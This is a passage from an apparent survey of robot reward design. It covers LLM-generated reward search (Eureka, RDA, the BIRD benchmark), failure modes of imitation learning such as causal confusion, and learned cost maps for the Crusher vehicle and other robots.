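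The experiment by Pan and colleagues shows that a more capable learner can turn an acceptable result into a bad one even when nobody has changed the reward. Five out of nine is not an estimate of how often engineers' rewards fail, because they made their proxies faulty on purpose. In most cases, though, the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated, so a designer might well have considered the proxy safe. A reward that worked with a small network needs testing again with a large one, and when results worsen suddenly, the earlier ones are little help in predicting it.

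### Rewards written by language models

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, handed the trial and error of reward design to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. Their method repeats four steps:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the parts of the simulator's code that define the robot's state and actions. It writes 16 reward functions in Python, each of which lists its terms separately.
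2. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each reward that runs without errors.
3. A task metric supplied with the benchmark scores the policies. In the tasks for two robot hands, the metric is the success rate.
4. GPT-4 receives the reward with the best score, along with a record of how the metric and each term changed during training. It then writes 16 new versions.

For each task, the team ran five searches of five rounds each, generating 400 rewards in total. The record of separate terms matters because the metric alone shows that a reward failed, but not why.

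Ma and colleagues print one of these rewards, for turning an object in a robot hand, along with its revisions. The first version added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip to the reward, so the hand earned more by keeping its fingers away. One revision corrected this. Another added a penalty for turning the object too fast, but the penalty shrinks as the object spins faster, from 0.2 points just above the speed limit of 0.5 to about 0.016 points at twice that speed. Anyone who reads the code closely can find this error, but the search selects rewards by how well their policies score, without checking the individual terms.

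The team compared Eureka's rewards on 29 tasks with those written by the researchers who designed the tasks. Eureka's rewards did at least as well on 24 of them, or 83%, and the average improvement was 52%. The learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for the human rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage, but Eureka had the advantage of choosing among hundreds of candidates using the same metric that decided the comparison. The result is good evidence that automated search finds rewards that train high-scoring policies, but much weaker evidence that GPT-4 understood the tasks better than their designers did.

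Later methods mostly changed how the search works. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) arranges earlier rewards in a tree, so the search can return to an idea it had abandoned. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model three roles: proposing unusual rewards, making cautious repairs and combining the best rewards so far. The paper reports average scores over six tasks of 2.49 for R2E and 1.46 for Eureka, on a scale where training on success alone gets 0 and the human-written reward gets 1.

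Much of that lead comes from one cabinet task, where the human reward rarely worked and R2E always did. Without that task, the averages are about 1.36 and 1.13. Both new methods still choose rewards using a metric that someone else supplied.

### Judging robots by video

A success rate doesn't measure how the robot succeeded. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) wanted a humanoid robot to push a package to a target. With Eureka's reward, the robot threw the package there instead.

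The RDA method replaces the task metric with a vision model's judgement. GPT-5 divides the instruction into subtasks, such as placing both hands on the package, and writes a reward for each one. After training, it scores every subtask from 0 to 1 from video and explains the scores. The reward with the highest average score goes into the next round, where GPT-5 can revise both the code and the subtasks.

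In one run, the humanoid moved the package by leaning its torso against it. RDA then multiplied the reward for moving the package by a measure of contact with both hands, so pushing with the torso alone no longer earned that reward. In an early round, the robot already delivered the package reliably but scored only 0.30 for following the instruction. By the last round, this score had risen to 0.68.

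| Tasks | Reward | Follows the instruction | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tabletop tasks | Human, with credit for progress | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| | Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| | RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | Human, with credit for progress | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| | Eureka | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| | RDA | 0.70 | 0.42 |

The success rates come from the simulators, but the scores for following the instruction, on which RDA wins, come from GPT-4.1. This is a different vision model from the one RDA uses to pick its rewards. If neither model can detect a problem on video, it won't show up in the results.

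*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) also used a video model to guide a search for rewards, but it measured the robots' gaits from the simulator's data as well. Two policies for making a four-legged robot trot got almost the same rating from a video model, 4.61 and 4.67 out of 5, but scored 9.8% and 86.8% on the simulator measure. That measure multiplies survival, speed, footfall and smoothness, so one bad component is enough for a low score. Even so, the ratings barely reflected a large difference between the gaits. Human evaluators preferred ROOT's policies to those of other methods in 51–63% of comparisons, a modest advantage.

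### Six methods under the same conditions

These papers use different tasks, language models and amounts of training, so their results are hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, from October 2026, presents BIRD, a benchmark for comparing the methods under the same conditions. The paper tests six of them: Eureka, RF-Agent, RDA, REvolve, R\* and CARD. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Each search trained 40 policies, except CARD's, which trained four.

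The 21 tasks came from four collections. Meta-World supplied ten tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer, and MuJoCo supplied five simple movement tasks. Assistax supplied four tasks in which a robot helps a person, for example by scratching an itch, and HumanoidBench supplied two, walking and crawling.

REvolve, which keeps several groups of rewards and combines members within each group, performed best on all but the humanoid tasks, where RDA did better. The team found no consistent differences among the other methods, which is surprising given how much their search procedures differ.

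The team then tested 30 individual design choices on nine tasks, adding them to Eureka, RDA and CARD wherever they applied. Only four clearly helped:

- giving the language model a history of its last four turns
- summarising the feedback it receives
- scoring policies by task success
- evaluating each policy at the point in training when it earned the most under its own reward

With 30 tests at the 95% level, chance alone would produce about one apparent improvement, so one of the four may not be real. Most of the more elaborate ideas made no clear difference. The team also built two methods by adding five simple changes to RDA, and these took the top two places overall. One had a video judge, and the other used the benchmark's own reward to choose among candidates.

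Higher scores did not mean that the rewards described the tasks better. Each benchmark comes with a *reference reward*, which the language model never saw. For four methods on ten Meta-World tasks, the team measured how far the generated rewards were from this reference, on a scale where 0 means that the two have the same best policies and about 0.7 means that they are unrelated. Over five rounds, the distance shrank significantly in only one of the 40 method-task pairs and grew in ten. Rewards closer to the reference also did not reliably train better policies. This is what one would expect if the search mainly finds rewards that suit the learner, as the reward design problem permits.

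### What the high scores looked like

To see whether high scores meant good behaviour, two of the paper's authors rated 257 video clips without knowing which method had produced each one. They judged whether the robot had completed the task and whether it had done so naturally, meaning in the way they expected.

On HumanoidBench, nine of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. The robots flailed wildly as they moved. The team also wrote two simple policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much reward as the trained policies, so the loophole is in the reference reward itself.

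This finding includes a count of the policies that did not pass, which collected cases lack. The count covers only two tasks and one family of rewards. Across the benchmarks, the raters gave 75 clips a high score for completion and judged 11 of them (15%) clearly unnatural.

In a worse case, a policy for scratching an itch scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the simulated patient's arm with a force of more than 3 kN, roughly the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain. The reference reward allowed this even though its designers had included terms for contact force. The policy scored poorly on Assistax's separate reward for patient preferences.

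The table uses a rank correlation to compare the raters' judgements of completion with the benchmarks' scores.

| Benchmark | Correlation | Average benchmark score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| MuJoCo | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The two lowest correlations have opposite causes. On HumanoidBench, the raters were stricter than the reward, which gave credit for upright forward movement that they did not accept as walking. On Assistax, they were more generous than the benchmark because, as with the faked grasp, the video often did not show whether the tool was touching the patient. Watching the videos therefore works well for catching a flailing humanoid but poorly for catching an arm that presses too hard.

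The ratings are limited evidence because they came from only two people, both of them authors who knew the purpose of the study. The two agreed much more on completion (a correlation of 0.83) than on naturalness (0.54). The HumanoidBench correlation is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.47. The main negative finding depends less on the raters' judgment, since most people would agree that rocking in place is not walking.

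Vision models had similar trouble scoring policies. On low-scoring policies, Claude Opus 5 came about as close to the benchmark scores as the human raters did. On high-scoring policies, its average error was about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for people. Such a judge is therefore least reliable when a search uses it to choose among its best policies. The judge also scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome. The team discovered this only when people looked at the clips, which the team then rendered again.

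### What people still have to supply

Automation removes most of the work of writing reward code, setting weights and revising them after each training run. On HumanoidBench, a complete search took an average of about 24 hours on one high-end graphics processor. That is short enough for a team to search again when it changes its learning algorithm, instead of keeping a reward tuned for the old one.

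People still have to supply the standard that the search uses to choose. Eureka uses a task metric. RDA uses an instruction, and Lee and colleagues had to write the instructions for the humanoid tasks because the benchmark had none. An objective put into words can still be wrong, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports finding inaccurate task descriptions.

The remaining error is the difference between this standard and what people want. Searching harder does not correct it, and may make it worse if Pan and colleagues' results about training policies also apply to searching for rewards. Before trusting a high score, a designer can write an obviously bad policy and check whether it scores as well, as the team did with the humanoid that hopped backwards. This takes a few lines of code and no training. A designer can also record quantities that video does not show, such as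 contact force, and set limits on them before the search begins.

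## Experiments on imitation without a reward

The behaviour of a cloned robot depends on everything in the recordings, including things that nobody meant to teach.

### Early comparisons

In *ALVINN* (1989), Pomerleau trained a small neural network to steer a van from camera and laser images. The first version learned from 1,200 computer-generated road images, each paired with the correct turn, and later training used real sensor data. The van followed a 400 m path through woods at half a metre per second, about as accurately as the best conventional system at the same university. Training took half an hour, while the conventional system had taken many months to develop and tune.

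That contrast does not compare demonstration with reward writing, because the half hour is computing time that excludes the work of building the image generator, and the months were spent on image processing. Pomerleau also warned that the network had to see how to return to the middle of the road as well as how to stay there, a need that arises from the problem of compounding errors.

Piot, Geist and Pietquin, in *Learning from Demonstrations* (2013), asked whether inferring a reward is worthwhile. Their error bounds favoured plain copying, because estimating a reward only added further errors. They then compared copying with two reward-inference methods on randomly generated decision problems, most with 50 to 100 states. Copying did well when the expert's true reward gave every state and action its own value. When the reward was sparse, inferring it worked better, and the advantage grew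 when they changed the effects of actions.

Their explanation is that a detailed reward makes most choices depend on what happens immediately, so copying loses less by missing the long-term purpose. Robot tasks often have sparse rewards, which would favour inferring the reward. But the team used an exact model of each problem to find the best policy for the inferred reward, and robots rarely have such a model.

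### How many demonstrations one task needs

Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, tested four imitation policies on a physical arm whose parts cost a few hundred dollars. The arm had 30 seconds to put a green felt ball in a basket while leaving two red balls alone. An operator recorded the demonstrations by moving a second arm, whose movements the robot followed. Cowling trained each policy on 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200 demonstrations, and tested every model on the same ten arrangements of the balls. Including side experiments, Cowling scored 1,340 attempts.

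ACT, which uses action chunking, and Diffusion Policy learned the task from scratch. SmolVLA and π0.5 had already been trained on recordings from other robots. Both are *vision-language-action models*, large networks that turn camera images and an instruction into robot actions.

| Policy | 12 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 1/40 | 11/40 | 18/40 | 37/40 | 35/40 |
| π0.5, pretrained | 16/40 | 28/40 | 27/40 | 30/40 | 29/40 |
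| SmolVLA, pretrained | 2/40 | 4/40 | 21/40 | 14/40 | 15/40 |
| Diffusion Policy | 0/20 | 6/20 | 25/50 | 6/30 | 12/30 |

Recordings of the tests show that ACT got further through the task when it had more demonstrations. With 12 demonstrations it always moved, but it usually closed its gripper beside the ball. With 25 or 50 it reached the ball in most attempts but then often lost its grip. With 100 it delivered nearly every ball. ACT needed far fewer demonstrations to learn the general course of the task than to become accurate enough to finish it.

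Pretraining helped π0.5 a great deal when there were few demonstrations. With 25 demonstrations it succeeded 70% of the time, a rate ACT needed between 50 and 100 demonstrations to pass. A demonstration lasted 17 seconds on average, so pretraining saved between 7 and 21 minutes of recorded motion. However, each π0.5 model took 10.6 hours to train, while ACT took 4.6 hours on a less powerful graphics card. The extra training time would be easier to justify on a task where each demonstration takes an expert ten minutes. SmolVLA's pretraining gave it no visible advantage over ACT with few demonstrations.

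The results at 100 and 200 demonstrations are harder to interpret. Cowling kept the number of training steps fixed, so π0.5 saw each image about 31 times with 12 demonstrations and only about twice with 200. π0.5's plateau may therefore reflect too little training. ACT's lead with 100 and 200 demonstrations is also uncertain, since 40 attempts give a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way.

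The training method affected π0.5's success more than the amount of data did. When Cowling fine-tuned it with a common method that trains only 0.07% of the network's weights, it succeeded in 4 of 110 attempts. When Cowling instead trained all the weights in the part of the network that produces actions, it succeeded in 130 of 200. Imitation removed the need to choose reward weights, but someone still had to find training settings that worked by testing them on the robot.

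### The hours behind a demonstration

The operator's 225 demonstrations total about 64 minutes of motion. The 1,340 test attempts took up to 19 hours, at up to 30 seconds each plus 20 seconds to put the balls back. A team that wanted one working policy would test far fewer models, but would still need to test some. The results also depend on how success is defined. Cowling counted a ball still in the gripper at 30 seconds as a failure, which decided the outcome of nine attempts in the main comparison.

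Cowling did not write or tune a reward for the same task, so the study does not compare the work of demonstrating with the work of writing a reward. OpenAI's simulated backflip experiment comes closest to that comparison. Human feedback took less time than writing a reward, but people gave it by comparing clips instead of demonstrating. For many tasks, demonstrating plausibly takes less work than writing a reward, but these experiments do not establish that.

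### Copying the wrong thing

At first, Diffusion Policy stayed at its starting position in 106 of 110 attempts. In each demonstration, the operator had paused before moving, typically for 2.8 seconds. At 30 frames a second, that is about 84 frames in which the recorded action is to keep still. A cloned policy matches those frames perfectly by keeping still, even though a motionless arm would earn no reward for delivering the ball.

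After Cowling cut the pauses out of the recordings, the policy failed to start in only 15 of 150 attempts. The pauses don't fully explain the failures, because ACT and π0.5 learned from the same uncut recordings and always started.

A policy can also learn to rely on a cue that merely accompanies the right action, a problem called *causal confusion*. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy that sees the dashboard can predict the driver's braking from the light and ignore the pedestrian in the road. When that policy drives, the light stays off until the policy brakes, so the light can't prompt it to start braking.

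A policy is even more likely to rely on the driver's previous action as a cue. Suppose a driver makes ten decisions a second and brakes once a minute for three seconds. A policy that always repeats the previous action is wrong on only two of the 600 decisions in that minute, the start and the end of braking. It matches 99.7% of the recorded decisions, but on the road it would never begin to brake.

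de Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the previous action to what the policy could see in two simple control tasks and three video games. All the policies predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on recordings held back from training. Those that saw the previous action nevertheless needed many more demonstrations to perform as well, or never did. In Pong, the extra information improved prediction and worsened play. Testing a cloned policy on more of the expert's recordings therefore does not reveal the fault, because the misleading cue is present there too.

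Their remedy trains one network to act on many subsets of its inputs, then runs it with various subsets and keeps the subset that earns the highest total reward. On the two control tasks, this found the true causes within tens of runs. But scoring the runs again requires a written objective. The team could instead ask an expert about selected situations, but that did not work on the video games. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) uses only the recordings to address the copying of previous actions.

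In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) tested causal confusion on a physical robot. The robot had to take a book from a shelf, pulling it out horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically if another book did. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls were correlated with a white background. The cloned policy succeeded only 44% of the time when the background was white, because it often pulled horizontally and made the upper book fall.

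The CUPID method runs the policy and marks each attempt as a success or a failure. It then estimates how giving each demonstration slightly more weight in training would change the average result. This identified the horizontal pulls in front of a white background as the harmful demonstrations, and rebalancing the data raised success to 84%. According to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a rival method that learned to tell failed attempts from successful ones attributed the failures to the stacked book, which was present in them but did not cause them. The team designed the task to contain a misleading cue, so the 44% shows how much damage such a cue can do, not how often one appears in real recordings.

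The problem also occurs when a reward is inferred. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which rewards learned from people's preferences relied on the wrong cues, even with many comparisons.

### Following a person in a changed scene

Cowling's robot worked in the scene where it had learned. In *The Imitator Game*, Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied robots that watch a video of a person and must achieve the same thing in a different scene. They defined four levels of difference, illustrated here by a person filling a cup from a teapot.

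| Level | The robot's scene | Success with no robot demonstrations of the task | Success after ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Same objects, same places | 21% | 42% |
| L1 | Cup moved across the table | 21% | 42% |
| L2 | Glass teapot and a mug | 17% | 39% |
| L3 | Water tap instead of a teapot | 22% | 29% |

The percentages are averages for four models on a physical two-armed robot, across five tasks that were not in their main training data. That data paired videos of people with robot recordings of 15, 30 or 45 other tasks. Human evaluators judged success without knowing the level or the model.

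In simulation, Zhou and colleagues tested nine models, some in several versions. Without robot demonstrations of the new tasks, none averaged more than 13% success across the four levels, though a model could have scored higher on the last level alone. Robot demonstrations helped far more than the video did. Training on ten demonstrations of each new task raised π0.5's success rate from 9% to 80%, even without the paired data.

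The paper treats L3 as a test of whether a robot understands the purpose of what it sees, but several of the paper's results suggest that much of the difficulty comes from perception and control.

At L0, the person's movement would still work if the robot could reproduce it. Yet without demonstrations of the task, the robots failed at L0 about as often as at L3, so whatever stopped them was already present before anyone swapped the teapot for a tap.

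π0.5 did not have to infer the goal from the video either. It received a written description of the person's intent, the layout of the objects and each step of the movement. It still succeeded only about 4% of the time on the physical robot without demonstrations of the task. Its arm shook, its gripper closed too early, and the left gripper often failed to close. A model may receive a goal in words and fail to connect it to movements, so this does not rule out poor understanding. It does rule out the need to work out the intent from video as the main obstacle for this model.

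Zhou and colleagues also checked whether the policies used the video. On familiar simulated tasks, they replaced it with a video of an unrelated task and left the robot's scene unchanged. ACT's success fell from 81% to 30%, and Diffusion Policy's fell from 67% to zero. The policies evidently used the video to select a task they had practised, which requires much less than understanding why someone fills a cup. ACT could apparently sometimes recognise the task from the scene alone.

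The drop from 39% to 29% after ten demonstrations is the best evidence that L3 poses a special difficulty, but about two-thirds of that drop comes from one model, XSkill, which fell from 56% to 29%. The robots had apparently also practised with the substitute objects, since every level had the same amount of training data and each task had only one substitute per level. So they could have succeeded by copying, without working out what the new object was for.

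In simulation, the drop at L3 almost disappears. On familiar tasks, the models succeeded 63% of the time at L3 and 62% at L0. Zhou and colleagues explain that the simulated robot could often handle the substitute object much as it had handled the original, whereas a real substitute differs in weight, shape and grip. If that is right, the physical robot's main problem was probably handling the new object.

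A control experiment could separate the two explanations by showing the robot a video of a person using the tap and then having it use the same tap. If success stayed near 29%, the tap would be hard to operate. If it rose to about 40%, the robot could operate the tap but had not recognized in the original experiment that it would serve the same purpose as the teapot.

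## Physical robots with hand-tuned and learned objectives

A learned objective can be compared directly with a hand-written one, unlike a cloned policy, which contains no objective. Engineers working on Crusher, an off-road vehicle that drives itself over ditches, boulders and dense vegetation, first tuned its objective by hand and later learned it from demonstrations. *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2010) compares the results of the two methods and the effort each required.

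### Why Crusher's costs were hard to tune

Crusher has no road to follow, so its planner needs a cost for every patch of ground. Perception software lists the features of each patch, such as the height of objects and the density of vegetation. A cost function turns the list into one number, and the planner looks for the route with the lowest total cost. The costs determine, for example, how much vegetation the vehicle will push through to avoid a small ditch.

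Crusher needed two cost functions. One used satellite images and aerial laser scans, which the team processed before a drive. The other used the vehicle's own cameras and laser scanners and updated the costs continuously. The software merged both sets of costs into a single map.

Engineers wrote the first cost functions by hand. A patch of terrain could have dozens of features, many with no obvious connection to driving. It is hard to say, for instance, whether a bluish patch is more dangerous than a greenish one. To test a change, the engineers had to drive the vehicle or replay recorded data. If the vehicle swerved around something harmless, the fault could lie in the perception, the planner or the costs. Because the costs were formulas over particular features, the engineers had to retune them whenever someone added or changed a feature, which happens often while a robot is under development.

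### Maximum margin planning

To teach Crusher, an expert drew routes on an overhead map or drove the vehicle by remote control. An algorithm then looked for costs under which Crusher's own planner would choose the same routes. In the simplest version, maximum margin planning, each feature has a weight, and the cost of a patch is the weighted sum of its features. Training repeats three steps:

1. Plan the cheapest route between the start and end of the demonstration, using the current weights.
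2. Add up each feature along the planned route and along the demonstrated route.
3. Raise the weights of features that the planned route has more of, and lower the weights of features that the demonstrated route has more of.

With F for the feature totals, η for the step size and λ for a small number that discourages large weights, the update is:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(F_{\text{planned}} - F_{\text{demonstrated}} - \lambda w)$$

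The planner requires positive costs, so if an update produces a cost that isn't positive, the algorithm moves the weights back to the nearest values that make all costs positive.

Suppose the direct route crosses 6 patches of grass and 4 of bushes, and the expert takes a detour over 14 patches of grass. Both weights start at 1, η is 0.05 and λ is 0.

| | Grass weight | Bush weight | Direct route | Detour |
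|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 10 | 14 |
| After one update | 0.6 | 1.2 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| After two updates | 0.2 | 1.4 | 6.8 | 2.8 |

The routes cost the same after one update, but training continues because of the *margin*. During training, the planner gets a discount on every patch that is not on the demonstrated route, say 0.1 per patch, so the direct route still costs 1 point less. After the second update, the detour costs 4 points less before the discount. That is more than the 1-point discount, so training stops. In *Learning to Search*, Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell describe the discount as a handicap that makes the learned costs work better on new routes.

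### LEARCH and imperfect demonstrations

A weighted sum prices each feature separately. It cannot make the height of plants matter only where they are dense, unless an engineer adds a feature for that combination. A nonlinear version called LEARCH, short for "learning to search", removes this restriction. It also plans a route and compares it with the demonstration. It then labels patches on the planned route +1 and patches on the demonstrated route −1, and fits a function R that predicts the labels from the features. Finally, it multiplies the old costs:

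$$C_{\text{new}}(F) = C_{\text{old}}(F)\;e^{\eta R(F)}$$

If η is 0.5, an R of 1 raises a patch's cost by 65%, and an R of −1 lowers it by 39%. Multiplication also keeps every cost above zero. R can be a neural network, a decision tree or another kind of function. Crusher's onboard costs had to be updated as fast as its sensor data arrived, so the team combined linear functions with a few extra features learned by small decision trees. Adding too many of these features worsened the results on new drives.

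People drive imperfect routes, some of which are impossible to reproduce. On uniform grass, the shortest route has the lowest total cost, whatever positive cost is assigned to grass. If a driver swings wide for no reason, each update lowers the cost of grass, but the longer route never becomes the lowest-cost one. Silver and colleagues limited the damage by giving the patches whose cost should rise the same total influence as those whose cost should fall. They also let the algorithm replace a demonstration with the lowest-cost route inside a narrow corridor around it. This smoothed out small wobbles, but wide corridors also removed useful information.

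A different problem arises when the driver learns something along the way. Suppose the driver heads straight on, discovers a dead end and turns around. The algorithm treats each moment of a drive as a separate example and assumes the driver was already planning the rest of the route. In the example from just before the discovery, the driver therefore appears to have planned a long detour with no visible obstacle to avoid.

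To find such moments, the team fitted a separate, very flexible cost function to each drive. They discarded the moments when the demonstrated route's cost still exceeded the planned route's by far more than in the rest of the drive. In one test, discarding about 10% of a drive improved the match on the rest of it and, slightly, on other drives.

This filter cannot distinguish a driver's mistake from a reaction to a hazard that the sensors missed. Silver and colleagues therefore suggest that an expert review the discarded moments, which may reveal a feature that the perception software lacks.

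### Results with overhead maps

For the hand-engineered overhead map, software sorted the terrain into classes and an engineer gave each class a cost. The team compared this map with a learned map of the same area, about 60 km², using test routes from a team member who had not worked directly on the overhead costs. The learned map had a 23% lower *validation loss*, which measures how far the planner's routes stray from the test routes on a scale from 0 to 1. This is good evidence that the learned map predicts people's routes better, which is what the algorithm trained it to do, but less direct evidence that it makes driving safer.

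Learned maps became the default in 2007 and 2008, and Crusher used them for more than 600 km of driving monitored by the project's sponsor. To compare the maps directly, the team drove two courses with each kind of map. They also drove one of the courses without any overhead map.

| Course | Overhead map | Distance | Average speed | Total cost | Highest cost at any point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
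| 1 | Learned | 6.63 km | 2.59 m/s | 11,108 | 24 |
| 1 | Engineered | 6.49 km | 2.38 m/s | 14,385 | 265 |
| 2 | Learned | 6.01 km | 2.32 m/s | 17,942 | 100 |
| 2 | Engineered | 5.81 km | 2.23 m/s | 21,220 | 518 |
| 2 | None | 6.19 km | 1.65 m/s | 26,693 | 225 |

The costs in the table come from Crusher's onboard cost function, which was still hand-engineered. By this measure, the learned map reduced the total cost by 23% on the first course and 15% on the second, although the routes were slightly longer. This is stronger evidence than the route comparison because the learning algorithm had not trained on the measure used to evaluate it. But the team drove each course only once with each map, and the totals don't capture any danger that the onboard function rated incorrectly.

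The team also timed both methods on a 2 km² site. An expert spent 40 minutes sorting the terrain into classes and 20 minutes tuning their costs, for a validation loss of 0.56. Drawing example routes for LEARCH took 12 minutes and gave a loss of 0.43. When LEARCH was limited to the terrain classes, which left only five numbers to set, the loss was 0.52. Better numbers for the classes explain about a third of the improvement. The rest came from using all the features, which a person could hardly have weighted by hand.

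### Results with onboard costs

The hand-written onboard cost function took far more work than the learned version. Over more than three years, engineers recorded 145 changes to its structure and more than 300 to its parameters. Silver and colleagues put the total at hundreds of hours. The demonstrations for the learned version, about 3 km of driving, took a few hours to collect, spread over several months. This comparison leaves out the work of developing LEARCH, which a later team would not have to repeat.

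Learning also solved much of the retuning problem. The team had stored the raw sensor data from the old drives, so it could process that data with new perception software and relearn the costs without any new driving.

The team then compared the engineered function with three learned ones, running 295 short trials of each. Crusher has a long-range planner that finds a route to the goal and a short-range planner that chooses the next movement from a limited set the vehicle can perform.

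| Onboard cost function | Average commanded speed | Safety stops per 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered | 3.24 m/s | 2.7 |
| Learned with the long-range planner | 3.34 m/s | 5.4 |
| Learned with the short-range planner | 3.28 m/s | 3.4 |
| Same, with adjusted demonstrations | 3.39 m/s | 3.0 |

Costs learned with the long-range planner doubled the rate of safety stops. They were high enough to steer that planner around obstacles but too low for the short-range planner, which controlled the vehicle. The most successful version first replaced each demonstration with movements the short-range planner could choose, then learned costs with that planner. It drove faster than the engineered version and backed up less.

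A learned cost can therefore work with one planner and fail with another, much as a hand-written reward may work only with the learning algorithm used to tune it.

Silver and colleagues conclude that their best learned version was about as safe as the engineered one. The evidence for this is thin because the rates correspond to only about nine and eight stops. With so few stops, the learned version's true rate could be less than half or more than twice the engineered version's. The evidence that learning saved effort is much stronger.

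Crusher's learned costs described terrain but not ways of driving, such as a preference for gentle turns. *Learning Autonomous Driving Styles and Maneuvers from Expert Demonstration* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2012) extended the approach to driving styles and manoeuvres. In head-to-head tests in simulation and on a real vehicle, the extended approach performed better than hand tuning and took less of the experts' time. The same three researchers ran both studies, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

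### Cost maps for pedestrian paths

At Oxford, Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner (2016) repeated the comparison with a different vehicle and a more flexible cost function. For *Watch This*, they recorded 13 people driving a converted golf cart on footpaths and cycle lanes in Milton Keynes, England, over a year. They cut the resulting 120 km of driving into more than 25,000 overlapping pieces about 15 m long. They then used maximum-entropy inference to train neural networks that compute costs from laser scans.

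The team's hand-written map follows three rules: a cell is an obstacle if its measured heights vary widely, the cart may not enter cells it cannot see, and every obstacle is enlarged by the cart's radius. These cautious rules rejected 44% of the test paths that people had driven safely, while the best network rejected 21%. Neither map accepted any of the artificial collision paths in the test, but the team had set the networks' thresholds to ensure this, so the result is not evidence that the learned map would reject every dangerous path.

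Learning did not guarantee an improvement. A simpler network rejected 47% of the safe paths, and a third network rejected all of them.

The researchers also tested a laser scanner tilted by 1°. The tilt made distant ground look uneven, so the hand-written map filled with false obstacles and rejected 97% of the safe paths. The learned map rejected 53%. It could adapt because the recordings showed people driving over the false obstacles. However, nobody retuned the hand-written map for the tilt, and correcting the scanner's calibration would have removed the fault.

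The learned maps were least precise around obstacles. People mostly drive down the middle of a path, so the recordings contain little information about its edges. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest adding examples of collisions, or asking an expert about the situations the robot encounters, as DAgger does.

### A cost function that worked only once

In *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016), a PR2 research robot had to put a plate into a dish rack. The team's hand-written cost function produced fast, aggressive movements that cracked a plate during training. One incident is not enough to estimate how often this happens, but it shows that an error in a hand-written cost function can cause damage before there is a finished policy to inspect.

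The team then learned a cost from demonstrations. Maximum-entropy inference needs a sum over all possible movements, which nobody can calculate for an arm in contact with objects. Guided cost learning estimates the sum from M movements that the robot tries. With c(τ) for the cost of a movement τ and q(τ) for how likely the robot was to try it, the algorithm minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(\tau_i^{\text{demo}}) + \log\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{e^{-c(\tau_j^{\text{robot}})}}{q(\tau_j^{\text{robot}})}\right)$$

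The first term falls when the cost function assigns lower costs to the demonstrations. The second falls when it assigns higher costs to the robot's own movements, especially those that currently have low costs. After each change to the cost function, the policy improves slightly under the new costs and the robot tries again, which shows where the cost function is still wrong.

People guided the arm through each task 25 to 30 times. The table compares the policy from this loop with an earlier method and with a new policy trained on the finished cost function.

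| Task | Earlier method | Policy learned along with the cost | New policy trained on the finished cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a dish | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring almonds into a cup | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

The pouring cost was good enough to train one policy but not to train another for new cup positions. Finn and colleagues point out that one can keep the policy and discard the cost, which is practical but gives up the main reason for inferring an objective. The dish cost did carry over to new positions, so the difficulty depends on the task.

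### Rewards learned from video

More recent methods estimate from video how far a task has progressed and use the estimate as a reward for reinforcement learning. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to predict, from the video so far and an instruction, what fraction of the demonstration has passed. The training data include about five demonstrations for each of 15 to 20 tasks in the robot's workspace, along with about 356,000 recordings from other robots. The network is trained to predict zero when the video does not match the instruction.

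Demonstrations show only success, so the network might learn to predict progress whatever happens. To prevent this, the team makes artificial failures by playing part of a video backwards. Suppose a 100-frame video shows a robot picking up a cup. If the video runs to frame 60 and then rewinds by 20 frames, the robot appears to drop the cup, and the correct progress value rises to 0.60 and falls back to 0.40. In simulation, the reward's ranking of failed, nearly successful and successful attempts had a correlation of 0.82 with the correct order with rewinding and 0.56 without it.

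On a pair of real arms, an hour of practice with this reward raised the average success rate over five tasks from 12% to 68%. With a rival video-based reward, it rose from 8% to 10%. None of the tasks needed a new demonstration at this stage, although two were similar to tasks in the original data.

A person still had to reset the scene and report each success during practice. A success earned the robot a bonus and ended the attempt. Because the robot also receives the progress reward at every step, a bonus that is too small makes waiting just short of the goal the best policy, as with the cube that the arm gripped but never lifted.

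The reward worked poorly for a task in which two arms pass a sponge and scrub a plate. It gave low scores to a successful demonstration, probably because the sponge was partly hidden and none of the recordings from other robots showed two arms. Zhang and colleagues also found that practice did not help a policy that started out confidently doing the wrong task.

*Beyond Pixels*, from May 2026, replaces the network with a short program:

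1. Someone identifies the important objects, by hand or with a detector, and software tracks points on them in three dimensions.
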